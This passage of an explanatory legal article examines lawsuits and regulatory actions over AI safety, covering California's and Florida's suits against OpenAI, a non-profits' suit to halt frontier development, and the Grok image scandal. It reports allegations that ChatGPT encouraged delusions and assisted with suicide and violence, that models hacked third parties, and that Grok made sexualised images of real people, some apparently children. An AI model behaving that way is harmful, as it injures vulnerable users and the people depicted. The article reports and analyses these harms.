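Bonta wants orders to stop the practices, restitution, surrender of profits and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 deceptive communications. If a judge counted a million readings of one false safety page as separate violations, at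 $2,500 each, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. A California appeal court extended this idea to a product in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), when it held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. The state might similarly argue that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But lead paint was in a huge number of homes, while the known harm at Hugging Face was a breach of one company, so the state will need to rely on the other incidents or on the risk of worse ones. The case is pending, and no court has found that OpenAI did what the state alleges.

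### How a promise becomes a yardstick

Suppose a developer's website states that staff review every serious hacking alert within an hour, but an alert sits unread while a thief spends six hours copying a web shop's customer list. In a negligence case, experts would argue about how quickly a reasonable company should respond. To prove deception, the state only has to show that the company missed its stated one-hour limit, that such failures were normal practice, and that the statement was likely to mislead. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the delay caused the theft.

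This applies to statements about any safeguard, so unfair-competition law is relevant to misuse even though none of these three suits concerns a criminal customer. It also covers smaller harms than SB 53, which requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A false promise to small businesses is actionable however little each of them lost.

A deception claim can't establish that safeguards were adequate, because a developer that promises very little and delivers it hasn't deceived anyone. Courts also tend to treat statements like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, which is too vague to count as a factual claim. Deception claims therefore encourage companies to promise less, as do fines for violating a developer's own safety framework. SB 53 partly counteracts this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid the risk of liability by saying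 nothing.

Federal regulators can use the same approach, since the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents.

### Warnings as evidence

On 12 November, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the industry's warnings rather than its assurances. It quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors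 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

California lists particular safeguards that OpenAI left out, while the non-profits argue that no adequate safeguards exist. They allege that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems and no realistic plan for preventing further harm. The practices they call unlawful include releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks or hack third parties, and developing superintelligence at all. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the non-profits want a court to bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

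That order is much harder to obtain than one about test procedures. A warning helps prove foreseeability, but it doesn't show that building the product was illegal. If courts treated candid warnings as admissions, companies would also have a reason to stop giving them. The plaintiffs would presumably answer that a company shouldn't be able to sell something it considers that dangerous just because it was honest about the danger.

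By 13 November there was no reported ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. Meta declined to comment. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit with the opposite complaint, reported by CBS News, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Whatever its merits, that suit could make companies nervous about agreeing on common safeguards, which plaintiffs in negligence cases would like to cite.

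### Violence, self-harm and ChatGPT

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over harms other than hacking. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

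Only some of these cases involve misuse, such as a user asking for help planning an attack on a neighbour, where the developer has to stop a person who means harm. A teenager in despair needs protection from the conversation itself, and a filter built to catch criminals may miss that danger. The states' theory covers both situations because it depends on what OpenAI told parents and other users about safety.

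OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Testers can check the "industry-leading" claim, which may sound like puffery, by running the same conversations on several companies' chatbots. These cases also consist of allegations.

Florida had sued separately on 1 June, naming Altman as well as the company. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Because Florida pleads both deception and negligence, its case could lead a court to consider what safeguards are reasonable, as well as whether OpenAI described its own accurately. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a statement from a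 privacy group that supports the suit, notes that Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

In late September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that after Florida's filing the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. If the filing prompted the pause, the state got much of what it wanted without a ruling.

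British Columbia's suit concerns a different safeguard, reporting users to the police. It alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had already detected a problem and banned the account the previous year, so the dispute is over what a developer owes potential victims after a ban. A duty to report every disturbing conversation would flood the police with reports about harmless users, such as novelists and worried parents. A workable rule would therefore need a threshold, such as a specific target or a stated plan.

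### Grok and the undressing of strangers

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit other people's photographs to make the subjects appear nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is based on only about 100 pictures, but the overall number was clearly large.

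Many users got these images without a jailbreak, by replying to a woman's photograph and asking for a bikini. xAI had either not covered this use or covered it very poorly, and the use was easy to foresee because "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs had been notorious for years. The burden of adding a safeguard was also small. On 9 January, X let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, and on 14 January it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A company that can announce a safeguard within weeks will struggle to argue that it was impractical before launch. The block may not have worked very well, though, since Reuters journalists were still getting sexualised images from Grok in early February.

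Regulators acted within weeks, mostly under laws written for social networks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. That law mainly covers content that people share, so Ofcom said it couldn't investigate images that the standalone Grok service created. Bonta opened an investigation in California on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

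The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before they introduce it. The Commission can therefore ask X for its assessment of Grok's image tools, and failing to make one before adding them would be a violation regardless of how many images followed. This is a better rule for judging safeguards than one that starts with the harm, because it focuses on what the company knew at the time. None of these steps, including the Commission's investigation, established by itself that X or xAI had broken the law.

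In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't address whether a model should have made the images. Minnesota went further and banned nudification tools. That ban comes closer to requiring a specific result than any of the laws on frontier models. It's feasible because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph, whereas a similar ban on tools that find software flaws would stop defenders as well as attackers. xAI challenged the Minnesota ban, and a federal appeals court, without giving reasons, has paused enforcement during the company's appeal.
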